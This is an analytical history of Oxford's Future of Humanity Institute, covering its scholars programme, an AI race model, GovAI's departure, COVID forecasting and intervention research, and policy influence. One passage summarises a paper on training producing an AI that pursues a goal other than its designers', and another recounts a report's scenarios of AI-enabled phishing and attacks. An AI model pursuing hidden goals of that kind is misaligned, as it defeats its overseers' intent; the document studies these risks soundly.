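Short contracts may also discourage dissent, because people who will soon need another job have a reason not to offend potential employers. Some evidence of this comes from British geography departments, where nearly a third of academic staff have fixed-term contracts. The Royal Geographical Society surveyed 364 academics about insecure work in these departments for its report *States of Precarity*. Times Higher Education's *Use of fixed-term posts 'stifling more critical research'* reports the society's finding that 83% of those on such contracts had considered leaving. FHI's scholars had more freedom than most temporary academics, since they chose their own topics and did not have to teach. But many of the jobs they might want next were at organisations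 that shared FHI's outlook, and often its main funder.

### Where the scholars went

Ten scholars left in the autumn of 2020. Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of them. (The first cohort had only nine members, so at least one of the ten must have joined later.)

| Next step in 2020 | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | 3 | Cassidy Nelson (acting co-lead of the biotechnology team), Chris van Merwijk (AI safety), Max Daniel (managing the scholars' programme) |
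| University study or research | 3 | Carina Prunkl (postdoctoral fellowship in AI ethics, Oxford), Ondrej Bajgar (doctorate, Oxford), Xavier Tierney (master's in economics, London School of Economics) |
| Think tank | 1 | Ashwin Acharya (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington) |
| Own non-profit | 1 | Ozzie Gooen (Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, with a $200,000 grant) |
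| Not public | 2 | |

Three of the ten stayed on at FHI, which happens to match Sandberg's figure of 30%. None of the eight went directly to an AI company or a government department.

These were only first steps, and nobody seems to have published a list of where the scholars were by 2025 or 2026. Sandberg says that the junior researchers "have gone on to great things", but he doesn't count them. Ough traces a few individuals. Fin Moorhouse, who spent two years at FHI as a young researcher working alongside Ord, was at Forethought by 2025, an Oxford non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

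FHI published a list of scholars' work that it was proud of, and warned that the list left out a good deal of private work. Van Merwijk co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which became a standard reference in AI safety. It examines how training might produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. Another scholar, Toby Newberry, worked with Ord to develop Bostrom's old blog post about a moral parliament into a technical report.

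The list also includes a prize-winning paper by Carla Cremer and Jess Whittlestone on early warning signs of major advances in AI. Cremer became one of FHI's best-known critics, and she and Luke Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over "Democratising Risk". She later told Ough that people should study the institutions and incentives that raise the overall level of risk, rather than sort existential risks into separate categories such as AI, disease and climate change. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes pandemics more likely because a few firms take the profits while everyone shares the danger. FHI usually answered that such work was valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially from a small institute. FHI had set up the programme because applicants were too narrow, and Cremer, one of its scholars, later made much the same complaint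 about FHI.

### Did it work?

The scholars' later success does not show whether the programme helped them. FHI picked 19 people from about 400 applications because it thought they would do well, and many of them would have done well anyway. Gooen, for example, might have found money for his non-profit without first spending two years in Oxford.

A fair test of the programme would compare the scholars with people who only just missed a place. FHI could have chosen scholars by lottery from the interviewees who met its standard, then asked both groups five years later what they were doing. Without a lottery, it could still have tracked the runners-up. People who turned down offers would make a worse comparison, because they presumably had better options.

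Even a good comparison would probably have missed all but a large effect, because the groups were so small. If half of 19 runners-up ended up working on existential risk, about 90% of the 19 scholars would have to do the same before a standard statistical test could reliably detect the difference. The result would also depend on how success was defined. If it meant a job in the field, Cremer might count as a failure, although she did what scholars were asked to do, which was to decide for themselves what mattered and work on it.

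Open Philanthropy does not seem to have waited for evidence of this kind. It made its grant for new scholars in May 2020, several months before the first cohort finished. It said that its committee saw the pros and cons much as it had for earlier grants, and that the committee's combined judgments had set the amount. That was a reasonable way to fund a young programme, but it did not evaluate the results. The scholars' testimony suggests that the programme gave some people time, contacts and confidence they would have had trouble finding elsewhere, but nobody has shown that it made them more useful to the world than they would otherwise have been.

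### The end of the programme

FHI opened applications for the third cohort in August 2020 and scheduled interviews for early October, so it probably made its offers just before the freeze. If all eight places went to new people, the programme had 27 scholars in total. A member of staff later wrote online that FHI had tried to recruit again in January 2021 but could not. On its website, FHI said only that the timing was more uncertain than usual, partly because of the pandemic. It also announced on its *Summer Research Fellowship* page that it would not take applications for that scheme in 2021.

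Lack of money did not prevent the programme from recruiting. Open Philanthropy recommended its large grant for early-career programmes in April 2021, but the same member of staff reported that the scholars' programme had still been unable to take on anyone new. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. Scholars had two-year contracts, so without a new intake the last posts would have ended by about the beginning of 2023.

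The format survived at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as a programme at FHI and was advertising one-year posts for "Research Scholars" in 2026. The posts offer a similar freedom to do research, advise policymakers or start something new, according to Fundit's copy of the advertisement, *GovAI Research Scholar*. The centre says that past holders have been seconded to governments, informed AI companies' safety frameworks and founded an organisation that builds safety tests for those companies.

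## The AI governance programme and its departure from Oxford

FHI's technical researchers studied how to build advanced AI safely. Even a complete answer would help only if developers used it, and a company or government that feared losing a race might decide not to. Sandberg gives this as the reason FHI added governance research to its safety work. The institute had modelled this problem mathematically several years before it had a team working on the politics.

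### A race in which caution is slow

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal publication 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

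Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ represents how much skill matters. If µ is 2, the largest possible gap in skill is worth twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. The team values winning at s and losing at s(1 − e), so the extra chance is worth se × ε/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens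 at

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, a similar calculation gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To catch up, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, where s is the leader's. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, so it stops trying to catch up once s is no higher than Δ/e. That is therefore the highest level of safety the leader can choose without being challenged.

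The table gives the risk of disaster that these formulas imply when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With µ, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win in a larger field.

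Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Armstrong and his colleagues called this an information hazard. Their abstract slightly overstates the result by saying that the danger grows the more teams know about each other. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, but 42% if all capabilities are public, an exception mentioned in the body of the paper. The paper's practical advice was to build trust between teams, encourage them to merge, and favour kinds of AI research in which skimping on safety gains little time.

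The model simplifies a lot by assuming that teams choose their safety level once, that there is a single winner, and that nobody can make or enforce an agreement. Some of these simplifications matter for the result about ignorance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Presumably a firm will hold back only if it can see that its rival is doing the same.

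The basic claim about competition has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's previous move. The participants were playing a game, so they faced lower stakes than executives running a company. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a more basic assumption, that racing benefits the racer. It argues that people overestimate the prize and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

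### Dafoe's programme

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied peace between great powers at Yale, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. The programme later became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and grew into FHI's largest team. GovAI's own documents date its founding to both 2016 and 2018, most likely because the work began in 2016 and the programme took the name of a centre two years later.

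Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) divided the subject into three parts. The "technical landscape" covered what AI would be able to do, how soon, and how hard it would be to make safe, and included FHI's expert surveys. "AI politics" covered how companies, governments and voters would compete over the technology. "Ideal governance" covered what institutions people would want if they could cooperate. For the racing model, researchers might use the first part to estimate how much skill matters compared with haste, and the second to estimate how many teams there would be and how much they would dislike each other.

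### Misuse, China and extreme profits

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) dealt with deliberate harm, rather than the accidents considered in the racing model. It followed a workshop in Oxford the year before. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led its 26 authors, who included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Both were then at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic.

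"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that AI would make existing attacks easier, make new ones possible and change what a typical attack looks like. Email fraud shows the first effect. Criminals have to research a person to write a message that will fool them, and this takes so much time that it is worth doing only for valuable targets. Software that does the research and writing makes it worthwhile to attack less valuable targets too. Security researchers had already built a program that wrote tweets to match each target's interests and got many people to click on a link. The report also covered physical attacks, such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a finance ministry and detonates it on recognising the minister, and political ones, such as faked videos and mass surveillance.

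Most of the recommendations were mild, for example that policymakers should talk to technical researchers and that AI researchers should learn from computer security. The controversial suggestion was that researchers might sometimes withhold results or share them selectively. In 2019 OpenAI, where Brundage by then worked, delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Many researchers objected that secrecy would also hinder people working on defences. The warnings about digital attacks have held up well. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) described increasingly notable uses of AI in both cyberattack and cyberdefence.

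Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, studied international competition in AI. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and many Americans concluded that China was about to overtake them. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Ding used Chinese-language sources to check whether this was true. He estimated China's and America's shares of the world total in hardware, data, research and commercial activity, then averaged the four to score each country's AI potential. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data. It had about 39,000 AI researchers, while the United States had at least 78,000.

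The score depends on rough proxies and gives each ingredient equal weight, so it is more useful as a correction to alarm than as a measurement. Ding also argued that Beijing did not direct everything, since local governments and private firms had their own aims, and that Chinese experts were discussing AI ethics and safety more than foreigners supposed. This mattered for the racing model because a team that overestimates its rival's speed or hostility will take unnecessary risks. His figures describe 2018 and offer little evidence about the current balance.

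In the third project, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed that AI firms promise in advance to share any extreme profits with humanity. A firm that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing, and it may gain goodwill. The report's illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of annual profit.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice owed |
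|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose that world output is $100 trillion and a firm makes $2 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion. On the next $900 billion it owes 1%, or $9 billion, and on the remaining $1 trillion it owes 20%, or $200 billion. The total is $209 billion, a little over a tenth of its profit. By comparison, the oil company Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest corporate profits ever, and would have owed roughly $600 million.

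*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) combines the proposal with the racing model. Teams that value what the winner's payments buy have less to fear from losing, which works like a reduction in enmity. In the table of risks above, halving enmity among five teams that know nobody's capability cuts the danger from 60% to 20%. However, a payment of a tenth of the profits would be unlikely to halve enmity.

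The difficulty is making the firm pay. A company with an income of $2 trillion could afford to fight the contract for decades, and might have enough political influence to get out of it. OpenAI has already set a discouraging precedent. It capped its investors' returns in 2019, when large profits were a distant prospect, and abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Why the programme left

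Sandberg writes that the team left in 2021 to escape bureaucratic restrictions that the Faculty's administration had imposed. GovAI said at the time that it was leaving because Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind and the university had told the group that he could not hold both posts.

GovAI's account was written closer to the event, and the group's earlier *Annual Report 2020* gives it some support. In that report, Dafoe signed as an Oxford associate professor, invited researchers to get in touch about jobs, and expected to open applications for a fellowship in spring 2021. Nothing in it suggests that the group was about to leave. But GovAI still had friends and colleagues in the Faculty and so had good reason to be tactful, while Sandberg, writing after the closure, had no such reason. The two accounts are compatible, since the job offer probably determined when the programme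 left, while the hiring freeze made leaving attractive.

The university's refusal was also defensible, because Dafoe would have been working for an AI company while running an academic centre that studied how to govern such companies.

GovAI relaunched as a non-profit later that year, in the same building as FHI. Dafoe became its president, and Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the programme for five years, became acting director. GovAI credited Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux with much of the work of moving. Its advisory board included Dafoe, Ord and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, which made a grant to GovAI that December. The new organisation therefore began with close ties to both an AI company and its own main funder.

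GovAI wasn't yet independent. It had no charity of its own, so Effective Ventures, a charity that had already handled a grant for FHI's administration, acted as its fiscal sponsor, providing a legal and financial home. According to GovAI's conflict of interest policy, Effective Ventures' trustees had authority over GovAI, and the advisory board's recommendations were not binding. The arrangement carried risks, as Bankman-Fried had been a donor to Effective Ventures, and after his companies collapsed the Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the charity.

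According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI finished separating from Effective Ventures in 2024. It is now an American charity with a British subsidiary. Dafoe and Cotra left when the advisory board became a formal board of directors. Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, later joined the board.

In 2021, GovAI gained control over appointments and fundraising, which FHI still lacked. GovAI said the new structure would let it do more to bring people into the field.

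### GovAI in 2025 and 2026

GovAI's annual reports record how quickly it has grown.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at year's end | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | $6.07m | $11.9m |
| Applications for three-month fellowships | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows | 36 | 81 |
| Research scholars | 14 | 15 |

GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025. About one in 220 applicants received a fellowship that year. The director's introduction to the 2025 report gives the number of fellows as 74, but 81 matches the 125% increase reported elsewhere in the report. For 2026, GovAI planned to open an office in Washington, host about 100 fellows and expand its research team by a quarter to a half.

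GovAI's funders in 2025 included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which had supported FHI. Only part of GovAI's funding that year is public. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) records one award of $441,613, less than 4% of GovAI's spending that year. GovAI has said it wants to rely less on a small number of donors, a dependence that continued after it left Oxford.

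Its research is more practical than FHI's was. One 2025 study compared the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found little difference. Another, by Luca Righetti, is closer to FHI's style. He asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five forecasters with strong records, reached similar middle estimates but were very unsure of them.

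GovAI's clearest influence on policy is in Europe. Anderljung was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their legal duties. GovAI has also lent staff to the British government and the OECD, and has given AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, which set out the risks they will not accept. It reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. This is evidence of access to decision-makers more than of effect on their decisions, since GovAI does not say which rules would have been different without it. Some fellows go on to work for the companies GovAI advises, which may make it harder for GovAI to criticise those companies.

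Several members of the original team now hold influential positions. Dafoe is director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* page, and remains a GovAI affiliate. Garfinkel still runs GovAI. By November 2025, Jade Leung, who was on the team when it launched in 2017, was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

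### Should FHI have left too?

After leaving Oxford, GovAI was free to hire, while FHI had shrunk by mid-2022 to its 2017 size. FHI's senior staff also considered leaving, but Ough reports that they valued the connection with the university and were reluctant to give it up.

They had good reasons, since FHI worked on subjects that, as Sandberg recalls, once attracted "sneers of derision", and an Oxford address made them harder to dismiss. Bostrom wrote in a 2018 poem that the institute's "unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule" by the university. Oxford also gave FHI access to doctoral students and to academic grants that a small charity would have struggled to win. Researchers who hoped to return to ordinary academic life would have found even a short Oxford post easier to explain to their next university than two years at an unknown non-profit.

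GovAI's success is also weaker evidence than it looks that independence would have saved FHI. ChatGPT came out a year after the relaunch, and governments and companies suddenly wanted advice on AI. Applications for GovAI's fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, which can't have had much to do with its legal form. There was no similar demand for work on the physical limits of distant civilisations. An independent FHI might have survived only by becoming more like GovAI and giving up much of what made it unusual.

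Still, by 2021 FHI probably should have left Oxford. The university's name mattered less after *Superintelligence* than it had when few people had heard of Bostrom, and it was no use to junior researchers if FHI was not allowed to hire them. The practical obstacles were manageable. FHI already had its own fundraising charity, and part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 offer was still uncommitted. Open Philanthropy would have had to agree to spend that money elsewhere, but within the year it was willing to support GovAI outside Oxford.

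Some people involved with GovAI also kept ties to Oxford. Ord stayed at FHI while he advised GovAI, and by 2025 he was on its board and a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The initiative's *Allan Dafoe* page lists Dafoe as a visiting fellow, a looser tie than the joint appointment he was refused in 2021. FHI might have kept some of Oxford's prestige in the same way, by moving its staff and money to a charity while a few senior people held part-time or visiting posts at the university.

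## The pandemic and the Institute's influence on government

FHI also advised governments on disease. Its biosecurity work grew after 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave £88,922 towards hiring Piers Millett, who had spent more than a decade working for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare. FHI's *Biosecurity Research Group* page says its researchers had consulted with the US National Academy of Sciences and the UK Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, among others. They also directed the safety system of iGEM, a contest in which about 300 student teams engineer organisms.

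The team worried most about engineered diseases. As biotechnology gets cheaper, more people will be able to make a dangerous virus, so the team studied which of them posed the greatest threat and how investigators might trace a virus back to the laboratory that made it. Gregory Lewis, a member of the team, asked whether scientists' reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He and David Manheim also compiled a list of accidents that exposed people to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016.

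Millett raised the same concerns at a closed briefing by Parliament's science office, POST, on 21 January 2020, two days before China locked down Wuhan. According to POST's notes, *Event summary future biosecurity risks* (2020), he warned that accidental releases become more likely as more laboratories hold dangerous pathogens. Another speaker, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), thought Britain was preparing well for pandemic flu.

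### The warning

Sandberg recalls that in early 2020 the team noticed the outbreak and told colleagues to get ready to work from home, but he gives no exact date. A better record is an interview of 11 February with Cassidy Nelson, a doctor on the team, published as *Cassidy Nelson on the twelve best ways to stop the next pandemic* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). At the time there were about 43,000 confirmed cases, over 99% of them in China. Nelson thought that governments were unlikely to contain the virus as they had contained SARS, and suspected that it was spreading undetected elsewhere. She thought it might die out or become a permanent seasonal disease.

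This was good judgement six weeks before Britain's first lockdown. The World Health Organization had already declared an international emergency on 30 January, so FHI was ahead of most employers and many governments, but not of public health experts.

Nelson was already meeting British officials, and the interview listed twelve policies her group wanted. One was to sequence all the genetic material in a patient's sample. Standard tests look for a stretch of genetic code from known pathogens, so they miss new ones. Sequencing everything and discarding the human material, about 98% of it, could reveal an unknown virus in the first few patients. Nelson estimated that a new disease usually went undetected for about 20 days after the first cases.

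### Epidemic Forecasting

Jan Kulveit, who worked on AI safety at FHI, expected epidemic modellers to let most governments down. According to *What we tried*, his account of the period, he thought they would concentrate on prestigious clients such as the British and American health authorities, use confirmed cases where they needed estimates of actual infections, and fail to show officials what would happen under different policies. When nobody better placed would act, he recruited colleagues and Czech friends and started Epidemic Forecasting.

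For the project, people with good forecasting records estimated quantities nobody could measure directly, such as the true number of infections in a few countries. Simple models extended these estimates to the rest of the world, and a larger model projected them under strong, mild or no restrictions. Sandberg says the website reached 10,000 users a day, but *Lead an ambitious COVID-19 forecasting project*, a job advertisement by the project's manager, gives that figure as the peak.

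The team soon received more requests than it could handle. It advised several regional governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling group at Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, but turned away the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people. It also advised a vaccine maker on where to hold trials. A trial needs enough participants to catch the disease, so a fading epidemic at the site can delay it by months. Kulveit concedes that this advice probably made little difference, because COVID was common in so many places. Confidentiality agreements cover part of the project's work, so it is hard to tell how clients used its other advice.

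By June 2020 Kulveit wanted to forecast the second wave about three months ahead, and a large funder from outside effective altruism had offered to pay. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have spent it on outside software engineers. Kulveit and Gavin Leech give a longer account in *How we failed*. Oxford could not take the money in a way that let them contract forecasters in time. They then tried to receive it through a charity, but the funder could pay only charities it had vetted, and it considered $100,000 too little to justify the vetting. FHI's fundraising charity did not register until November 2020. No effective altruist funder funded the project either. The manager was also leaving and looking for a successor.

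Ough includes the refusal among the delays that FHI staff believed were costing lives. The refusal could have cost lives only if governments would have acted on the forecasts. Britain's scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown in September 2020, but the government waited until November. Forecasts might have mattered more in countries without such advisers, but Kulveit and Leech claim only that their forecasting would probably have been the best of its kind for Western countries.

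### Which restrictions worked?

To forecast an epidemic, the team needed to know how much each restriction slowed it. They started a database of government responses, unaware that another Oxford group was building one too. They stopped maintaining theirs when they saw that the other group had 100 volunteers, but later collected a smaller, more carefully checked dataset for their own study.

*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) covered 41 countries, 34 of them in Europe, between 22 January and 30 May 2020. It appeared online in *Science* that December and in print in 2021. Jan Brauner held one of FHI's doctoral scholarships, and Kulveit was the last of the 19 authors.

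They worked backwards from reported cases and deaths to the number of new infections each day, allowing about 11 days from infection to a confirmed case and 22 from infection to death. That gave them the reproduction number, R, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. Their model assumed that

R = R₀ × exp(−α₁x₁) × exp(−α₂x₂) × …

where R₀ is the number without restrictions, each x is 1 when a measure is in force and 0 when it is not, and each α is the strength of that measure. Countries introduced measures in different orders and at different times, which let the model separate most of their effects. The strength of a measure could also vary somewhat from country to country.

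| Measure | Estimated cut in R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, added to the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% |

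The average R₀ was 3.3. Closing schools and universities multiplied it by 0.62, closing high-risk businesses by 0.82 and limiting gatherings to ten people by 0.58, which together brought R down to about 0.97. Some countries might therefore have stopped the first wave without ordering everyone to stay at home. An influential earlier study from Imperial College London found a large effect for "lockdown", but used the word for the whole package of measures.

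Brauner and colleagues reran the analysis under 206 different sets of assumptions. Stay-at-home orders had a small effect (below 17.5%) in 96% of them, and the ten-person limit on gatherings had a large effect (above 35%) in 99%. Several of the team had just examined how fragile such estimates can be, in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (2020).

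Other researchers reached broadly similar results. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, which covered 20 countries, also found that gathering bans and school closures had sizeable effects. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe in 2020* found little extra benefit from stay-at-home orders, but warned that measures may look weak only because governments imposed them last.

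Agreement between these studies is less reassuring than it looks, because they share a weakness. People changed their behaviour before governments told them to, and a model that explains changes in transmission by official measures can give those measures the credit. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* therefore treats its own results as associations, not causes. Brauner and colleagues tested for hidden influences but accepted that they could not rule them out. School closures may have worked partly by frightening parents, and most countries shut schools and universities so close together that nobody could separate the two. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* still describes the evidence on lockdowns as contested. (It also gives Brauner's interval for small gatherings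 as 29 to 54%, which makes the estimate look firmer than it was.)

The published paper also left out what Kulveit and Leech call the main point of the research. Their first draft included a survey of how much people disliked each restriction, so that a government could weigh the restriction's burden against its benefits. The team dropped the survey because reviewers had so many objections to it. A minister could learn from the published paper that closing schools and universities cut transmission by more than a third, but not whether the closures were worthwhile.

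Sandberg ranks the study among the ten "most widely referenced" papers ever published in *Science*. That is wrong if "referenced" means cited. The citation index Scinapse lists 763 citations for it, while the journal's most cited papers have more than 10,000. The claim comes from a score for online attention, including social media posts. In March 2021, the Future of Humanity Institute correctly reported that the paper had the seventh highest such score of anything in *Science*. Altmetric, the company that calculates the score, ranked it 12th of 83,338 by 25 April 2024, about when Sandberg's report came out. Altmetric classed 90% of the X users who had shared the paper as members of the public and 6% as scientists.

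### *The Precipice*

Ord published his book in March 2020, about two weeks before Britain locked down. He argued that humanity's power to destroy itself had outgrown its wisdom, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
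| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

If the risks are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, which is close to one in six given how rough the estimates are. Ord based them on his own judgement of the evidence, not on the output of a model, and warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. They also allow for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks.

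The evidence behind these estimates varies a great deal. The figure for natural dangers is the best supported in the table and adds almost nothing to the total. It rests on the fossil record and is close to what Snyder-Beattie's method gives for the two million years of the genus *Homo*. For AI, Ord started from the view of many experts that there was roughly an even chance of machines outperforming people at almost everything within the century. His one in ten then implies a one in five chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive, a number that can't be derived from surveys or the fossil record. This AI estimate is the most speculative in the table, yet it makes up more than half of the total, which falls to about 9% without it.

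### How far the influence went

Sandberg writes that the book "has influenced policy in the United Kingdom and at the UN", but he doesn't name a policy it changed there. Influence is easier to judge on a four-step scale: an official body invites someone to speak, quotes them, adopts a recommendation, or changes what it does as a result.

| Case | Highest step reached | Who else was involved |
|---|---|---|
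| Talks to Parliament by FHI staff | Invited to speak | CSER and public health experts, at the 2020 briefing |
| Bostrom at the UN, 2015 | Invited to speak | Not known |
| UN *Human Development Report*, 2020 | Quoted, in an essay by Ord | The report's main authors |
| Johnson's UN speech, 2021 | Quoted | Nobody |
| *Future Proof*, 2021 | Quoted, by a minister | Several other organisations |
| Czech COVID-19 restrictions | Policy changed | A small committee |

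Sandberg names eight FHI staff whom Parliament had invited, including Bostrom, Ord, Dafoe and Nelson. He leaves out Millett, so there were at least nine. An invitation can reflect the organisers' interest more than Parliament's. A group of MPs and peers interested in future generations co-hosted the January 2020 briefing, and three of the six speakers came from FHI or CSER. Sandberg also says that Bostrom was invited to address the UN General Assembly in 2015, but Ough says only that Bostrom briefed a UN committee.

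Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021. He compared humanity to a teenager and said, in Ord's words, that we are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson was urging other countries to cut their carbon emissions ahead of that autumn's climate conference in Glasgow, although Ord's book had put the existential risk from climate change at a hundredth of the risk from AI.

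Ord wrote six pages on existential risk for the UN's *Human Development Report* and advised the Secretary-General's office on future generations. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations. It is hard to credit Ord with much of it, because member states negotiated the text and UNESCO had adopted a declaration on the same subject in 1997, eight years before FHI was founded.

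*Future Proof* proposed ways for Britain to prepare for extreme risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published it, and its eleven authors included Ord, Nelson, Lewis and Millett as well as people from CSER and elsewhere. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech. In a separate FHI report, Ord recommended a system that large companies use, in which departments manage their own risks, a central office under a chief risk officer checks them, and an independent body checks both. A House of Lords committee also called for a chief risk officer that December. In 2022 the government created a Head of Resilience instead, which was at most a partial adoption of the idea.

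In 2024 the British government published voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, intended to stop people from buying the material to make a dangerous virus. Nelson's twelve policies had included better control of DNA suppliers. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and people in the DNA industry were already working on screening when she gave her interview, and they may have influenced the guidance more than she did.

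The clearest policy change was in the Czech Republic. By his own account, Kulveit was a key member of the small committee that designed PES, a system that tightened or relaxed the country's restrictions according to a measure of risk. He also helped set up the scientific group that guided the Czech government from March to June 2021. PES lapsed along with the restrictions it controlled. Kulveit did this work mostly outside Epidemic Forecasting, so FHI's part in it was only indirect. FHI employed him as an AI safety researcher, and he was free to spend a year on something more urgent.

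## The dispute with the Faculty and the hiring freeze

FHI was free to choose its research, but it needed permission to hire people or raise money. From about the end of 2020 it could rarely get that permission. This freeze followed about ten years of friction with the Faculty, much of it over small things.

### The monthly meetings

When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came to FHI in 2011, he found that his new colleagues blamed the Faculty's head of administration, whose name he thinks was Tom, for blocking everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked as an administrator, got to know him, and they began meeting monthly to go through FHI's plans.

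FHI found that it could do nearly everything it wanted, though it sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been skipping or tell somebody who needed to know. Skipping these steps had made a lot of extra work for Tom. Once FHI began following them, he regularly worked overtime to help it meet deadlines. One Easter Monday, he used the university's authority to help resolve a visa problem that had left a researcher's wife stuck at an airport.

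Ó hÉigeartaigh told this story after FHI closed, because he thought its former staff were giving a one-sided account. In his view, FHI seriously harmed itself by being uncooperative about matters that had little to do with its intellectual independence. He remembered Bostrom being stubborn about fonts and expensive cups as well as about research, and FHI treating too many dealings with the Faculty as battles to win. He thought an institute with unusual ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways.

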